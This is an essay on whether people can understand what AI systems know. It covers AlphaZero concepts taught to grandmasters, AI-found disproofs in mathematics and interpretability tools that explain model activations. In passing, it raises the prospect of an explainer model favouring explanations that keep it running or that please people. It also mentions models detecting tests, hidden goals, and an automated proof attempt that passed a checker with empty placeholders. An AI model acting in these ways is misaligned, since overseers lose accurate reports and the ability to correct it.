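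### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess champions

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and replies. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that human players lack, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations that helps to account for a plan. To find one, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with inferior lines from the same position, and looked for a direction v such that

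v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the preferred and the inferior line. For example, if the activations are (3, 1, 2) in the preferred line and (1, 1, 4) in the inferior one, the direction (1, 0, 0) scores 3 and 1, so it passes at that step. Among the directions that passed at every step, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which favours directions that involve few units. They concentrated on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because whatever the program learned last was more likely to be new to people.

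Most of the directions Schut and colleagues found were useless for teaching. To filter them, the researchers took an early copy of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained the copy on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This removed 97.6% of the directions. They then removed 27.1% of the rest by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct a concept's direction more accurately than patterns from grandmasters' games. About 17 of every 1,000 directions passed both filters.

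Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
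|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. But with about four puzzles per concept at each stage, one lucky answer changes the score on a concept by about 25 percentage points. The grandmasters did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, worse on 2 and the same on 3. If studying had made no difference and each change was equally likely to be up or down, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be improvements about 5% of the time.

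The study also had no control group of players. The grandmasters may just have learned that AlphaZero tends to play strange, quiet moves, and looked for those. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players this experienced look for unusual ideas anyway. When they taught the copies of AlphaZero, they controlled for general learning by training some on random positions. Doing the same with a second group of grandmasters would show whether the particular concepts mattered. The study is decent evidence that top players can pick up something from AlphaZero in a short time, but it provides little evidence about the other 983 candidates in every thousand.

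It is also unclear what the players learned. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated to that same square. The resulting positions differed only in the pawn move, which weakened the black king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and get a better position. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. This explanation of one position is easy to follow, but it is much harder to say what the position has in common with the other puzzles for the same concept. Schut and colleagues warn that their own descriptions may not capture it.

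Some of what a chess network learns may be even further from human ideas. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect familiar concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers might contain ideas that no player has, or familiar ideas in a form that the test missed. Kästner and Crook are optimistic about the first possibility, because scientists have often invented new concepts when the old ones failed. The grandmasters' results fit this view, although nobody has yet put what they learned into words.

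### Checking a proof and understanding it

The difference between knowing that something is true and understanding why is clearer in mathematics than in chess. AI systems now produce proofs of famous results, and mathematicians can be certain of a result well before they understand it.

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős showed in 1946 that a square grid gives many such pairs. A point near the middle of a large grid of whole-number points has 12 others at a distance of 5: four in its own row and column, and eight that are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other. Shrinking the grid by a factor of five makes these distances 1. Some other distances give each point more partners, but the number rises slowly as the grid grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better,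 meaning that for every fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing ever larger arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs for one fixed ε. Erdős's grid comes from a single number system whose numbers have two whole-number coordinates, while the model used an infinite sequence of number systems with more and more coordinates.

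Nine mathematicians checked the proof and rewrote it. The construction needs many numbers of length 1, which it makes from the factors of prime numbers by choosing between each factor and its mirror image. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model used many primes once each. Ten primes, for example, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 choices each time the number system grows by one step, but the proof then has to control all ten. Will Sawin, one of the nine, read the proof and saw that a single prime was enough. Using one prime 1,023 times also gives 1,024 choices, because the factor can appear anywhere from 0 to 1,023 times, with its mirror image making up the rest.

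The nine also switched to a slightly simpler family of number systems, built the argument around two lemmas, and traced its main ideas to earlier papers. They describe part of the original as "unnecessarily subtle". A reader who has taken a graduate course in algebraic number theory can follow their proof in a few pages. In their explicit example, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so n^(1+ε) reaches twice n only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Nobody could have discovered the effect by drawing points.

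Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests measuring how hard such a proof is for people to find by the length of the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert could instead try every possible hint, so Gowers counts a hint of k bits as 2ᵏ and adds the time t needed to complete the proof. A ten-bit hint that leaves 500 units of work would score 1,024 + 500 = 1,524. One useful hint here, "look for a counterexample", could take a single bit, although it would have surprised most experts, who believed the conjecture. Gowers guesses that the full series is fairly short, since much of the necessary mathematics already existed. By this measure, an explanation can be short because the reader already knows a lot, like the line about capitals that relied on an atlas.

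A computer can check the proof without this understanding. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version written in 14,831 lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. This version assumes two earlier theorems. Someone who trusts the checker and those theorems can be sure that Erdős was wrong without knowing why. But people still have to check that the code states the right theorem. Park reports that another automated attempt filled a gap with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing.

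The Jacobian conjecture is an even clearer example. It concerns rules that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The conjecture is that any such rule that is reversible near every point is also reversible as a whole. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample with three variables, found with the AI system Claude Fable. It sends three different points to the same point, so it is not reversible as a whole. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that machine-checked verifications appeared the same day.

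The day after the announcement, Terence Tao (2026) wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the example was very quick to verify but looked like "a massive miracle". For the rule to be reversible near every point, over a thousand coefficients in one calculation have to cancel, far more than anyone could adjust. Building on explanations that others had found, Tao worked out a version with fewer such coincidences.

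Tao starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Any of the three factors of (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) could be the linear one, so multiplication sends three different inputs to the same cubic. But it is reversible locally. If the linear factor is x − 1, a small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so the root near 1 must still belong to the linear factor. Tao then gets down to three variables by fixing the scale of the factors and keeping only a slice of the possible cubics. For the right slice, the remaining inputs are equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, which is what a counterexample needs. He can confirm this equivalence by algebra but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

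Park summarises the difference as "A proof is a product. Understanding is a capacity." A machine can produce a proof, but the capacity to interpret, test and extend it belongs to people who have trained for years, just as nobody becomes a surgeon by watching recordings of operations. The unit distance proof supports this. Sawin could replace ten primes with one because he saw what the primes were for, which a reader who had only checked each line might have missed.

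The claim that this capacity must reside in human minds is harder to defend. Tao used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm calculations, and Alon's group used one to find a reference. These tools helped people understand, even if the tools themselves did not understand anything.

These proofs are also an unusually favourable case. Mathematicians wrote most of the earlier work that the proofs build on, and a proof is already a series of reasons, unlike a network's weights. Victor Wang, also one of the nine, thinks even a slightly longer argument might have been harder to verify, because fewer people would have spent time on it. The nine explained the theorem, which is a different task from explaining the network that proved it.

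### AI systems that explain other AI systems

If people's attention is scarce, AI systems could do the reading and give them a summary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method from Anthropic that attempts this for a model's activations. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered activation is close to the original. Nobody has to supply the right description, so in principle the method could report things that nobody had thought to look for.

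In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four versions that Anthropic released. A separate language model read only the descriptions, then answered questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense, and picked out the text's true continuation from ten candidates. The same model then checked each claim in the descriptions against the original text.

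| Model described | Questions answered correctly | Continuations identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

So the descriptions were informative even though most of their claims had no support in the text. In one case, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly said that the text was giving someone's real name, but it offered three incompatible names, all wrong. This can happen because training rewards any wording that helps to recover the activation, and a false name may do that by showing that a name belongs there. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three models, unsupported claims and badly written sentences became more common as the recovered activations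 improved.

The last column of the table probably overstates the error rate, because it compares the descriptions with the text and not with the model's computation. Suppose the text is "The capital of Spain is" and the description mentions Madrid. The text doesn't support the mention of Madrid, but the model may have computed it. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls doubtful descriptions "implausible" instead of "false" for a similar reason. Even so, readers can't tell which claims in a description to believe, and checking them takes the work that the description was meant to save.

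A measure of confidence would help people judge when to trust models that put activations into words. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, compared five ways to get one, using a test in which these models tried to recover secret words trained into other models. The most reliable method was to list the possible answers and have the model score each one. Like a probe for harmful intent, this helps only when someone already knows what to look for.

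Other systems run experiments instead of describing activations directly. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the parts of known circuits and asked it to work out what each part does. It made about 14 tool calls per part, for instance to replace the part's activity and see how the output changed. Its explanations were competitive with those of human experts on six tasks but didn't consistently match them, and a simpler system that saw a fixed set of results did about as well.

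The scoring was also unreliable. The agent's model seemed to have memorised the published answer to at least one task. In another case, the experts may have been wrong. They had described one attention component as focusing on the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 passages, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues also used a third language model, GPT-5, to judge whether the agent's explanations of the model it studied matched the experts'.

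The main worry about this approach is that people who don't understand a network would have to trust a second network that they don't understand either. If the second network has its own faults, or has learned to give explanations that people like, its readers may not notice. Sarkar raises the possibility that a sufficiently advanced model would favour explanations that help keep it running.

Trust matters less when a claim is much easier to check than to find. Nobody has to trust Claude Fable to accept the Jacobian counterexample, because anyone can put the three points into the formulas. A claim about a circuit can sometimes be nearly as easy to test. If an agent reports that one component tracks which type of quotation mark opened a quotation, a researcher can change that component's activity and see whether the model closes the quotation differently. Automation would then be a shortcut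 in the search, because the agent would try many ideas and people would test only the few that survive. The claim that a model has no hidden goals can't be tested this way, because it concerns everything in the model, so people would still have to trust the agent.

### One person's grasp or a community's

Whether any of this gives people understanding depends partly on what understanding is. On one account, it is an individual's grasp of how things depend on one another. Kästner and Crook describe grasping something as being able to use it to draw inferences, make decisions or carry out further tasks. Unlike someone who has only memorised AlphaZero's moves, someone who understands the queen sacrifice can say what would happen without the pawn move.

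By this standard, Tao understands most of the Jacobian counterexample and can say exactly which step he can only calculate. The grandmasters are a borderline case because they found good moves in new positions, which is a further task, but nobody tested whether they knew what the moves depended on. No individual will understand the whole of a large language model unless someone finds an explanation short enough for one person to hold in mind, so the earlier arguments about length still apply.

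On the other account, a community and its tools can hold understanding that no member has alone. Kästner and Crook describe the search for mechanisms as a collective practice with shared skills, tools and concepts. Park thinks the real asset is the community that could receive the unit distance proof. In the companion paper, for example, Gowers writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail. Daniel Litt, who checked the number theory, had little experience of the unit distance problem. Together, the nine could verify the proof, simplify it and say where similar methods would probably fail.

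If understanding can be shared in this way, no one person has to grasp the whole explanation. It could run to thousands of pages, with each specialist knowing a few circuits and software finding the relevant page. Dividing the work can make an otherwise impossible task feasible, though still expensive. By Sarkar's estimate, one person reading eight hours a day would need nearly four thousand years to get through the text that trained GPT-3, while a thousand people sharing the reading would need nearly four years.

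When understanding is shared among many people, they can miss how the parts fit together. Each of the thousand readers would know roughly a thousandth of the text, and none would notice a contradiction between two readers' passages unless somebody compared notes. Similarly, one specialist might understand how a model detects that it is being tested, and another what determines whether it refuses a request. If the danger lies in how the two mechanisms work together, both specialists could be right about their own part and still miss the danger.

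The collective account also counts too much as understanding if the tools do everything. If a computer held accurate explanations that no person could read, people could use it to predict a network's behaviour, but it would be odd to say that they understood the network. It is reasonable to require that someone in the community can use the tools to work out what would happen if part of the network were different, and can recognise when the tools are wrong. For the unit distance problem, the Lean proof meets that requirement only together with the nine mathematicians.

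Understanding a language model would take a great deal of skilled labour, and models may change faster than people can study them. Kästner and Crook think this effort may be justified only where the stakes are high. They also see an advantage in requiring some understanding before a risky system goes into use, because the delay would give democratic institutions time to respond. The public would still have to trust experts, as it does with most technology. That trust often rests on the belief that someone understands the system, which is not yet true of today's largest models.
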